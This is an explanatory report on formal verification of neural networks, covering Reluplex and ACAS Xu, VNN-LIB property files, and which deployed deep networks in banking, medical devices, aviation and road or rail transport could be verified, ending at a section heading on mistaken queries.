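# Neural network verification in finance, medicine and transport: what keeps it from deployed systems, and how it could inform deployment decisions

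## What a neural network verifier proves

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves. An engineer writes down a requirement, for instance that a credit score never falls when an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the network meets the requirement for every input in a stated range, or to find an input that breaks it. The best-known early application, in 2017, was to an aircraft collision avoidance system, and researchers have since tried the method on credit models, medical devices and vehicle software. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their account of the field's annual contest, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) observe that deployed deep-learning systems in areas such as autonomous driving largely lack formal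 guarantees.

### The network and the question

A feed-forward network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. The inputs might be the distance and speed of a nearby aircraft, the outputs a score for each possible manoeuvre. The computation runs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

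ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Layer i computes Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Vᵢ is the layer's list of values, Wᵢ its table of weights and Bᵢ its list of biases. The weights and biases are set during training and then stay fixed, so the trained network is an ordinary but very long formula.

The graph of a ReLU has two straight pieces, one for when the unit's sum is positive (active) and one for when it is negative (inactive). If an engineer knew which piece applied to every unit, the network could be treated as a linear function, and fast methods for linear problems have existed since the middle of the last century. Verification is difficult because the engineer doesn't know which piece applies to each unit.

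Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the problem in one line. Given a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, decide whether

for every x: if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

P and Q together form a property, and a property together with a network forms a query. Both conditions usually consist of linear inequalities, such as "input 3 lies between 0 and 1" or "output 2 is smaller than output 5". The most studied property is local robustness, where P admits every input within a small distance ε (the perturbation radius) of a given input, and Q requires the network to give all of them the same classification.

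A test, by contrast, runs the network on one input and checks the output. A million tests cover a million points, but even a single real-valued input between 0 and 1 can take infinitely many values. Earlier certification work on airborne collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) judged this insufficient to show that a neural network version had no faulty behaviour between the sampled points. However, testing can exercise the complete system under realistic conditions and estimate how often it fails, whereas a proof covers all of P without accounting for which inputs are likely.

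### A proof by hand

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how a verifier works. Let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1,

and let the property be that y never exceeds 1.5. A reader may notice that y is simply the absolute value of x, so that the property is true. A verifier has only the weights to go on.

The method that needs the least computation is bound propagation, which starts from the range of the input and works out a range for every later value. Since x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1]. Adding the two ranges puts y in [0, 2]. That bound is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. Interval arithmetic adds the two maxima as though a single x could produce both, but ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1, and ReLU(−x) reaches 1 only at x = −1.

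Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x is in [0, 1], then ReLU(x) is in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is 0 because −x is never positive, so y is in [0, 1]. If x is in [−1, 0], then ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is in [0, 1], so y is again in [0, 1]. The two cases cover every permitted input, so y never exceeds 1, which is less than 1.5 and completes the proof.

Tighter bounds can sometimes do the same job without a split. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using that line for both units gives

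y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1,

because the x cancels. Linear bound propagation, as this refinement is called, keeps track of how each value depends on the input and so avoids the mistake of adding two maxima that never coincide. According to Ladner and colleagues, the strongest tools of 2026 run it on graphics processors and combine it with systematic case splitting, under the name "branch and bound".

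A verifier that only propagates bounds is incomplete, meaning that it cannot settle some queries however long it runs. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a verifier of this kind built inside a proof assistant. It returns "safe" if the computed output range excludes a violation and "unknown" otherwise, as such tools usually do. Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every query by splitting it into smaller cases until it has either proved the property or found a violation.

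Verification can take a very long time because the number of cases grows exponentially. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, which for 300 units is a 91-digit number. Cleverer algorithms prune most of the cases in practice, but Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every large instance of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

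The proof translates 3-SAT, a classic hard puzzle, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its three terms to be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's terms, with 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can be used to compute 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that answered every query quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

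### Three answers

A query ends in one of three ways: proved, counterexample or timeout.

If a verifier reports "proved", an engineer can state that the network's output satisfies Q for every input satisfying P. The result does not cover inputs outside P or show that Q was the right requirement, and it normally applies to an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. It also depends on the verifier being sound, meaning that it never reports "proved" when the property is false. Interval bounds are sound because the computed range always contains the true range of outputs. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 contest, instead samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if the extremes it found stay within limits. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound".

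Even when a verification algorithm is sound, the code that implements it can have bugs, so the contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. A newcomer called Agate had 955, and its developer reported a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The tally does not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, although a false proof is far more dangerous to someone who relies on the tool.

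A counterexample is a concrete input on which the network violates the property. It requires little trust in the verifier, because anyone can check it by running the network on that input, as the contest organisers do. The engineer may then say that the property as written is false. Whether the violation matters is a separate judgement, because the input may never arise in operation or the property may have been too strict.

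If a verifier times out, or an incomplete tool returns "unknown", the property has been neither proved nor disproved. Even after a long search that finds no violation, the unexplored cases could contain one.

### The files a verifier reads

A verifier usually takes two files. The first holds the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format to which most machine-learning frameworks can export. The second holds the property in VNN-LIB, a small language of logical assertions. For the example worked above, the assertions would look like this:

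```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (> Y0 1.5))
```

X0 is the input and Y0 the output. The last line negates the requirement because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. The verifier looks for values that satisfy all the assertions at once. If none exist, the answer is "unsat" (unsatisfiable), and the property is proved. "Sat" means that the verifier has found a counterexample. Newcomers easily read the two words the wrong way round. If an engineer forgets to negate the requirement, the verifier will look for values that meet it instead of values that violate it.

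Before these conventions took hold, a user who wanted to check a result with a second verifier had to translate the query for each tool. *DNNV* (2021) presents a program that does those translations, and reports that the verifiers of the time had no consistent input format. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the split into two files is meant to let a verifier work directly on the model file that goes into deployment, whereas other logical formats would need a re-encoded copy that can't be run. Version 2.0 fixes several weaknesses of the first version, including the lack of a precise definition of what a query means.

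### ACAS Xu and the Reluplex paper

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a new family of collision avoidance systems. Its developers had stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for use on certified avionics hardware, so they explored neural networks as a replacement. The prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Together, the networks took up less than 3 megabytes.

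Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it appears, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Six hidden layers between the inputs and outputs contain 300 ReLUs in all. The networks are tiny by machine learning standards, but earlier dedicated verifiers had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

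Katz and colleagues built their verifier, Reluplex, on the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first allows values that violate the ReLU function. It then corrects the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after five corrections to that unit have failed to resolve the violation. Once it had split about a tenth of the units, tighter bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others. On eight simple trial queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and the general-purpose logic solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none.

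The main experiment checked ten properties. In Property 3, for example, P requires the intruder to be 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead and flying towards the own aircraft, with both aircraft above stated speeds. Q requires that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

| Property, in words | Networks | Answer | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
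| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and closing: no clear of conflict | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the own aircraft: no clear of conflict | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
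| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
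| 10. Intruder far away, narrower conditions than in 6: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

That makes 171 queries, which took about ten days of computing. Of these, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. (Later accounts vary on the number of properties; Cordeiro and colleagues give nine.) Reluplex used rounded floating-point arithmetic, so its developers did not claim full soundness for these answers.

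The developers judged the behaviour that violated property 2 acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 showed that the network disagreed with the original lookup table, as simulations had also shown, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also tested the local robustness of one network at five points, using five radii. They found a counterexample within a radius of 0.05 of the first point, but proved the network robust within 0.025. They proved it robust at all five radii around the fifth point, but the time rose from 6 seconds at 0.01 to about four hours at 0.1. The size of the input set can affect the running time as much as the size of the network does.

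The benchmark has since become easy. The 2026 contest set 186 queries from the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that propagates bounds without splitting into cases, found 54 of the proofs and 38 of the counterexamples, which gives some indication of how much case splitting contributes.

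All ten properties concern a single moment, with one set of readings and one advisory. None of them requires that the aircraft stay apart. An advisory turns the aircraft, which changes the readings that the network receives next. Engineers use the term closed loop for a network together with the vehicle, patient or process that its outputs change and that supplies its next inputs. Some verifiers can check closed loops. For example, CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, can check whether a car controlled by a network keeps a safe distance over a set period. Such tools usually cover only a fixed number of steps because questions about unlimited running time are often undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer them all (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*). Katz and colleagues left to later work the question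 of whether following the ACAS Xu networks' advisories prevents collisions.

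## Where deep networks carry critical decisions, and which of them can be verified today

The ACAS Xu networks remained prototypes, and the standardised system still gets its advisories from lookup tables. A proof about the networks is therefore not evidence about the collision avoidance equipment on aircraft. An engineer who wants verification to inform a real deployment first has to find out where deep networks already influence serious decisions.

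Official counts of "AI" are a poor guide to where deep networks are used, because they mix neural networks with older techniques such as scorecards and decision trees. A scorecard adds up points for each fact about an applicant. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and gradient boosting, a popular refinement, adds up the outputs of hundreds of small trees. Researchers have built separate verification methods for trees, but the verifiers in this field are designed for neural networks.

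### Banks

Over 85% of the large banks supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) now use AI, according to *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), the consultancy iason's summary of an ECB speech. Far fewer use it to score borrowers. In 2025 the ECB held workshops with 13 banks, of which ten used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. According to ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), these were about 67% of all the supervised banks that reported AI credit scoring in production and 26% of those that reported AI fraud detection in production. That implies roughly 15 banks with credit scoring systems and 38 with fraud detection systems, out of the 110 that reported for 2024.

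Most of those systems are not deep networks. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that the 13 banks mainly used decision trees for both tasks, and that neural networks appeared mainly in fraud detection. The supervisors warn against generalising from such a small sample, and the findings rely on the banks' descriptions of their own systems. The workshops also left out non-bank lenders, some of which may rely more on networks. Even so, deep networks that decide on loans seem to be uncommon among large European banks.

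The degree of human control varies with the size of the decision. Banks often automate decisions on small retail loans, while for larger ones loan officers use the model's output as advice. Fraud models run in real time and send alerts to investigators. ECB Banking Supervision found that in some cases the "human in the loop" only explains the credit decision to a customer who asks. Few of the banks had an explicit fallback procedure in case the AI failed.

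Trading is harder to survey because the ECB workshops did not cover it and firms have commercial reasons to keep their models secret. A trading network would typically take in recent prices and orders, and its developers would retrain it as markets change. Firms can limit the damage from a network's mistakes with ordinary code that blocks any order above a set size or too far from the market price.

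### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. The 4 September 2026 update has 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide. That would be about 1,230 radiology devices. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reported 1,039 imaging devices after the December 2025 update, nearly 80% of a list of just over 1,300. The share may have fallen slightly, or the two compilers may have defined imaging differently. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* covers a study of the list that also found growth concentrated in "image-rich diagnostic specialties".

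The list covers AI of any kind, and many manufacturers do not name the algorithm in their public summaries, so the total does not show how many devices use neural networks. Deep networks are so common in image analysis that most of the radiology entries probably contain one. A typical device marks a suspicious area on a scan or moves an urgent case up the queue, and a radiologist still reads the scan. A few devices return a result without a specialist looking at the image, such as LumineticsCore, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease.

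Networks that set a dose or control a device are much rarer. Insulin pumps that adjust their own delivery are on the market, but most run conventional control algorithms, and neural networks for the task are still mostly confined to research. These networks need few inputs. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces 24 readings in two hours, and a controller would also use recent insulin doses and perhaps the size of a meal.

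### Aircraft

In aviation, prototypes are unusually easy to distinguish from products, because equipment on a civil aircraft needs a regulator's approval. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, November 2024) stated that commercial aircraft contained no AI components. A year later, the US pilots' association AOPA reported in *Daedalean PilotEye* that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation.

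The system widely expected to be first was PilotEye, a traffic detector from the Swiss company Daedalean and the avionics manufacturer Avidyne. A camera on the aircraft films the sky ahead, and neural networks with millions of parameters detect aircraft, gliders and birds, sometimes from only a few pixels. The system then alerts the pilot, who decides what to do. According to Aerospace Testing International, it can detect a Cessna 172 at 2 miles. If two light aircraft approach head-on at 120 knots each, that leaves about 26 seconds before they meet. The plan is to eventually connect the detector to an autopilot, which would make some of those decisions without the pilot.

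AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* reported in June 2025 that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the American FAA had completed two of four audits, and that Daedalean expected certification by the end of the year. The target was Design Assurance Level C, on a scale from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected traffic detection to follow a runway warning system within 12 months. No announcement came by the end of 2025. In January 2026 Aerospace Testing International reported that the drone manufacturer Destinus had completed its purchase of Daedalean for about $225 million and that civil work would continue, but did not mention a certificate. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public report that either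 regulator has certified the detector. EASA's general rules for AI were also still proposals in September, according to AVweb.

Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS) estimates during the approach whether the aircraft can stop before the end of the runway, and warns the crew if it can't. In December 2025 Brazil's regulator, Anac (2025), issued a special condition for AI in aircraft, including neural networks, in connection with its approval of the system. EASA has since certified ROAAS for Embraer's E2 jets. Air Data News' *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets* lists speed, weight, flap setting, braking capability and runway condition among the system's inputs, but attributes the calculation only to "algorithms developed by Embraer", so it is unclear whether the version approved in Europe contains a neural network. If it does, it is a far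 better candidate for verification than PilotEye.

Cameras can also guide a landing. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a report for the FAA, describes such a system. Daedalean's chief executive said in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025) that guidance to a known runway or helipad was more advanced than finding a safe place to land in open country, though both remain prototypes.

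Maintenance prediction attracts less attention than landing, although it accounted for 34% of the aerospace applications in the 70 papers that Luettig and colleagues reviewed. The usual tools are random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process sensor measurements in sequence and retain information from earlier steps. They might predict how many flights an engine part has left. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes AI as already supporting many airline operations, with the harder certification questions arising in safety-critical roles. A maintenance engineer can inspect a part before acting on a forecast, and scheduled inspections still catch some of the faults that a forecast misses.

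### Roads, railways and freight yards

Deployment of deep networks is most advanced in road vehicles. Driver assistance systems use them to find lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and the driver is supposed to take over when something goes wrong. Luettig and colleagues describe version 12 of Tesla's driving software as a significant step towards "end-to-end" AI, in which a network covers the whole path from camera image to steering and braking. They also cite 400 US crashes in the year to May 2022 involving cars with partly automated driver assistance. That figure doesn't show how often the software was at fault or how many miles the cars had covered. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

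These systems take far larger inputs than the benchmark networks. A car with eight one-megapixel colour cameras supplies 24 million numbers to its networks at each moment, whereas an ACAS Xu network takes five.

Obstacle detection for trains on open lines is mostly at the trial stage. Long braking distances make it especially demanding. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop. At that distance, a standing adult is roughly seven pixels tall in the image from a camera whose 1,000 rows of pixels cover ten degrees. If a network recognised people only within 300 metres, the train could not stop in time, though braking could still reduce the speed of impact.

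Driverless vehicles already operate in enclosed yards. Embotech, a Swiss company, announced in January 2026 that its autonomous tractor for ports and factories had received a safety certificate from the inspection body TÜV SÜD. The company says an AI system drives the tractor while a separate "deterministic safety path" guards it. The safety case can then rest largely on conventional software, so verifying the network brings less benefit.

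### The systems side by side

Manufacturers seldom publish the size of their networks, so the sizes marked "typically" in the table are rough figures for that kind of network, not measurements of a particular product.

| System and status in 2026 | Inputs | Approximate network size | Decision it drives | Who can override it | Cost of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring network; in service, but trees are more common | Dozens of facts about the applicant | Typically thousands of parameters | Whether to lend, and at what price | Loan officer; often nobody for small loans | Unfair refusal, or a loan that defaults |
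| Fraud-detection network; in service | Tens to hundreds of facts about a payment and account | Typically thousands to millions | Whether to raise an alert | Investigator, after an alert | Stolen money, or a blocked customer |
| Trading network; use largely undisclosed | Recent prices and orders | Unpublished | Whether to buy or sell | Trader; automatic order limits | Rapid financial loss |
| Radiology network; in service | A scan with up to millions of values | Typically millions | What to mark, or which case to read first | Radiologist | Late or missed diagnosis, or needless tests |
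| Retinal screening; in service | Photographs of the eye | Typically millions | Whether to refer the patient | Specialist, but only after a referral | Avoidable loss of sight |
| Insulin-dosing network; mainly research | Dozens of glucose readings and past doses | Typically thousands | How much insulin to deliver | Patient, if awake and alert | Dangerously low or high blood sugar |
| Driver assistance; in service | Several camera images | Typically millions or more | Steering and braking | Driver | Crash |
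| Robotaxi; in service in some cities | Cameras, often with radar and laser scanners | Typically many millions | All driving | No driver on board | Crash |
| Rail obstacle detection; trials | Camera and other sensor images | Typically millions | Whether to brake | Train driver, if there is one | Collision, or a needless emergency stop |
| PilotEye traffic detection; no certificate reported | Camera images | Millions | Whether to alert the pilot | Pilot | Mid-air collision |
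| Camera-based landing guidance; prototype | Camera images | Typically millions | Path to the runway or helipad | Pilot | Crash on landing |
| ROAAS runway warning; certified, type of model unconfirmed | A handful of physical quantities | Unpublished | Whether to warn of an overrun | Pilot | Overrun, or a needless go-around |
| ACAS Xu networks; prototype | 5 numbers | 300 ReLUs, about 13,000 parameters in each network | Which way to turn | Depends on the aircraft | Mid-air collision |
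| Maintenance prediction; in service, partly with trees | Series of readings from dozens of sensors | Typically tens of thousands or more | When to inspect or replace a part | Maintenance engineer | Failure in service, or a part discarded early |

The column on overrides makes some systems look safer than they are. A pilot can ignore a false traffic warning, but gets no warning if the detector misses a glider. Passenger Terminal Today's *Smiths Detection wins ENAC certification for APIDS on Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX* describes airport baggage software, certified in Italy in July 2026, that lets operators review only the images on which it has raised an alarm, so no operator will correct its decision to pass a bag. For many of the systems in the table, human oversight protects mainly against false alarms, although misses are more harmful.

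### What makes a network worth verifying

A good target for verification has few inputs, each with a meaning of its own. More inputs usually mean a larger space to search, and meaningful inputs help because the engineer has to write the condition P as inequalities on them. This is easy for "income is at least 30,000 euros", which limits a single number, but nobody knows how to write "there is a glider ahead" as inequalities on pixels that cover every glider, background and angle of light. A verifier can still check local robustness on an image, but a network that missed the glider in the original image may pass the check by also missing it in every slightly altered version.

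The model should also change rarely, since a proof holds for one set of weights and the engineer has to repeat the queries after retraining. None of the banks in the ECB workshops let a model keep learning after deployment, and Daedalean fixes its networks before installing them. Fixed networks may still need replacing, though. Daedalean's chief executive told Scerri that the company could load improved versions periodically, and a bank may need to retrain a fraud model whenever criminals change their methods. An overnight run can repeat every proof for a small network, but a new version of a large one may be ready before the verifier has finished checking the old version.

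Verification also needs a requirement that someone can state without pointing to examples. An experienced lender can say that a higher income, all else equal, should never lower a credit score. A radiologist can recognise a tumour but can't define one as a set of pixel values, which is why developers train networks on thousands of labelled scans. Daedalean's chief executive, quoted by AOPA, makes the related complaint that a trained network has no lines of code that an engineer could check against requirements.

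Verification is worth the effort when errors could cause severe harm. Skilled people need weeks or months to write properties, run the tools and examine the counterexamples, and the risk of a wrong film recommendation does not justify that work. The benefit is greatest when a rare error can be disastrous, because testing is likely to miss rare errors. If a fault affects one input in a hundred million, a million random tests have only about a 1% chance of finding it.

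Finally, no simpler safeguard should be able to prevent the same failure. Three lines of ordinary code can stop an insulin pump from ever delivering more than a set dose, whatever dose the network outputs, so proving that the network stays below that maximum is redundant. But the pump could still deliver a permitted dose at the wrong time, such as when blood sugar is already low and falling, and a proof about the network could help there. Engineers should therefore list the existing safeguards first, then look for the failures they don't prevent.

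### Why the most critical networks are often the hardest

The camera-based systems in the table meet the condition on severe harm but fail those on inputs and requirements. Luettig and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted aerospace applications by criticality and complexity, with the uses that scored high on both clustered in computer vision. This happens because developers turn to deep networks when they can't write down the rule they want, as with recognising a pedestrian, and a verifier would need that same rule as the property to check. When engineers can state the rule fully, they can often program it directly without a network.

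Verification can currently support only limited claims about perception networks, so most of the evidence has to come from testing and from the design of the surrounding system. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a joint study with Daedalean, considers how to combine a traffic-detection network with conventional tracking software and monitoring for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can examine these additional components with established methods even when they cannot prove properties of the network.

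The main exceptions are networks that imitate an existing calculation. Developers may want the network because it is smaller or faster than the original, as with ACAS Xu. They can use the original as a reference when stating requirements. A network that approximates a slow dosing or steering algorithm has the same advantage. If the hardware has room for the original, using it as a safeguard takes less effort than verifying the network, so the case for verification is strongest when the original does not fit.

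A runway overrun warning would be another exception if its developers used a network. Its inputs are physical quantities, and some requirements follow from simple mechanics. With constant braking, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that touches down at 150 knots instead of 140 needs about 15% more runway to stop. An engineer could require that a warning never disappears when speed rises and all other inputs stay the same. A reviewer can assess this monotonicity property without any knowledge of neural networks.

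Luettig and colleagues built an experimental system, ADIMA, that identifies an electrical device on a connector using only the voltages measured at a series of currents. One network checks whether the device resembles a known device, and another identifies it. The intended uses include emergency lighting, at assurance level A. If the system mistook another device for a lamp and powered it as one, it could start a fire, which the developers class as a catastrophic failure. The inputs are a few voltages, so an engineer could ask for proof that the system rejects every voltage curve in a stated range that lies outside those of the approved lamps.

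Credit scoring is the clearest candidate among systems already in service. The inputs have names, the weights stay fixed between releases, and lending policy contains requirements in plain words. The harm to an applicant can be serious, although a review can often reverse it. Credit scoring is weakest on the last criterion, because a bank can instead choose a scorecard or a constrained tree model that by design never penalises a higher income. Verification is worthwhile if a bank can show that its network predicts defaults appreciably better than those simpler models.

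## Turning a requirement into a property that can be checked

A collision avoidance system must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. Before a verifier can check this requirement, someone has to decide what range of distances and speeds it covers and how far off the nose still counts as straight ahead, then write those decisions as inequalities on the network's inputs. This translation is often the first obstacle in a verification project.

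### Three kinds of property

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the properties that researchers verify into geometric properties, hyperproperties and domain-specific properties.

Geometric properties depend only on distances between inputs and ignore what the inputs mean. The best known is local robustness. For a network f and a chosen input x̂, it requires that

for every x: if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

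The double bars stand for distance, and ε and δ are small numbers that the engineer chooses. For a classifier, the usual version drops δ and requires the network to assign x and x̂ the same class. Distance between inputs often means the largest change in any single input value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.02 lets every pixel become lighter or darker by about five of the usual 256 grey levels. Another geometric property, local equivalence, requires two networks to give similar outputs near a chosen input, which is useful when engineers have compressed a network to fit smaller hardware.

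Hyperproperties apply to any input, including those far from known examples, and typically compare two inputs or two networks. Global robustness requires similar outputs for any two inputs within ε of each other. No useful classifier could meet this requirement if "similar" meant "the same class", because inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Katz and colleagues therefore compared the network's scores for the two inputs. They placed two copies of the network side by side, which doubled the number of ReLUs, and succeeded only on small networks. A newer variant, confidence-based robustness, allows the class to change close to the boundary. Monotonicity in a credit model and some definitions of fairness also compare two inputs.

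Domain-specific properties, such as those for ACAS Xu, use the meaning of the inputs. Writing them takes someone who knows the domain, whereas a short script can generate local robustness queries for any network and any set of examples. But a pilot can judge whether a domain-specific property is the right one to require, and would struggle to judge whether 0.02 is the right ε for a robustness query.

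### Pixel changes and real disturbances

A proof of local robustness on photographs can sound like protection against bad weather. Fog, however, mixes the brightness of every pixel with the grey of the fog. If 70% of the original light gets through and the fog has a brightness of 0.8, a dark jacket at 0.2 becomes

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38.

That is a change of 0.18, nine times the radius of 0.02.

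Raising ε to 0.18 creates a different problem. Suppose a pedestrian has a brightness of 0.45 and the road behind has one of 0.60. Changing each by 0.075 brings both to 0.525, and the pedestrian disappears. The property would then require the network to report a pedestrian in an image that no longer shows one.

An engineer can model fog with a formula in which, for one photograph and one fog colour, each pixel is a linear function of the share of light that gets through. That share, between 0.7 and 1, can then be the only input to the query, and a proof would cover every density of uniform fog in that range for that photograph and colour. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones and scatters light from headlamps, so experiments would still have to show that the formula is close enough to real fog.

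Differences between medical scanners are also hard to specify, because another manufacturer's machine can change the sharpness, noise and contrast of the entire image. Unfamiliar pedestrians are even harder. A picture of a person in a wheelchair holding an umbrella differs more than slightly from every photograph in the training set, and nobody has a formula for turning one of those photographs into it.

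### Property 3, from sentence to query

The inputs of ACAS Xu are physical quantities, but translating a one-sentence requirement into a property that can be checked still takes several decisions. Property 3 applies when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, because the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues give the bounds in feet, radians and feet per second. They measure angles counter-clockwise from −π to π, so a relative heading of π means the intruder is flying in the opposite direction. They state only lower bounds for the heading and the two speeds. The upper bounds, π and 1,200 feet per second, come from the networks' input range.

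The network takes normalised inputs rather than raw values in units such as feet and radians. Its developers normalised each input by subtracting a central value and dividing by the width of a range, which brings all five inputs to a similar scale. The published network files contain these central values and widths. For the shortest distance, the calculation is (1,500 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 ≈ −0.303531.

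| Input | Physical range | Subtract | Divide by | Range in the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X0, distance | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.303532 to −0.298552 |
| X1, angle to intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | 0 | 2π | −0.00955 to 0.00955 |
| X2, intruder's relative heading | 3.10 to π rad | 0 | 2π | 0.49338 to 0.5 |
| X3, own speed | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 650 | 1,100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| X4, intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 600 | 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

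Rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up, as in the last column, keeps the whole original set inside the query. Rounding the other way would leave a thin strip unchecked. The assertions in VNN-LIB 1.0 are then:

```
(assert (>= X0 -0.303532))
(assert (<= X0 -0.298552))
(assert (>= X1 -0.00955))
(assert (<= X1 0.00955))
(assert (>= X2 0.49338))
(assert (<= X2 0.5))
(assert (>= X3 0.3))
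(assert (<= X3 0.5))
(assert (>= X4 0.3))
(assert (<= X4 0.5))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

Y0 is the score for "clear of conflict". The last four lines negate the requirement. They all hold only when Y0 is the lowest score or tied for the lowest.

The query is much narrower than the sentence, and anyone who reads only the sentence will think that the proof, though valid, covers far more than it does. A speed of 980 feet per second is about 580 knots, so the query excludes light aircraft. At such speeds the horizontal gap closes in less than a second, so the proof cannot show that the warning comes in time to be useful. The heading bounds cover intruders whose headings are up to 2.4 degrees to one side of directly opposite, but omit the mirror-image range from −π to −3.10. A trained network need not behave symmetrically, so checking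 the other side requires a second query. Katz and colleagues also left out three of the 45 networks, those for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The query covers about one forty-millionth of the volume of each network's input range.

### Mistakes that end in a proof

An engineer who examines a counterexample may notice a mistake in the query. The answer "unsat" (proved) comes with no input to examine, so a mistake that leads to a proof can easily go unnoticed.

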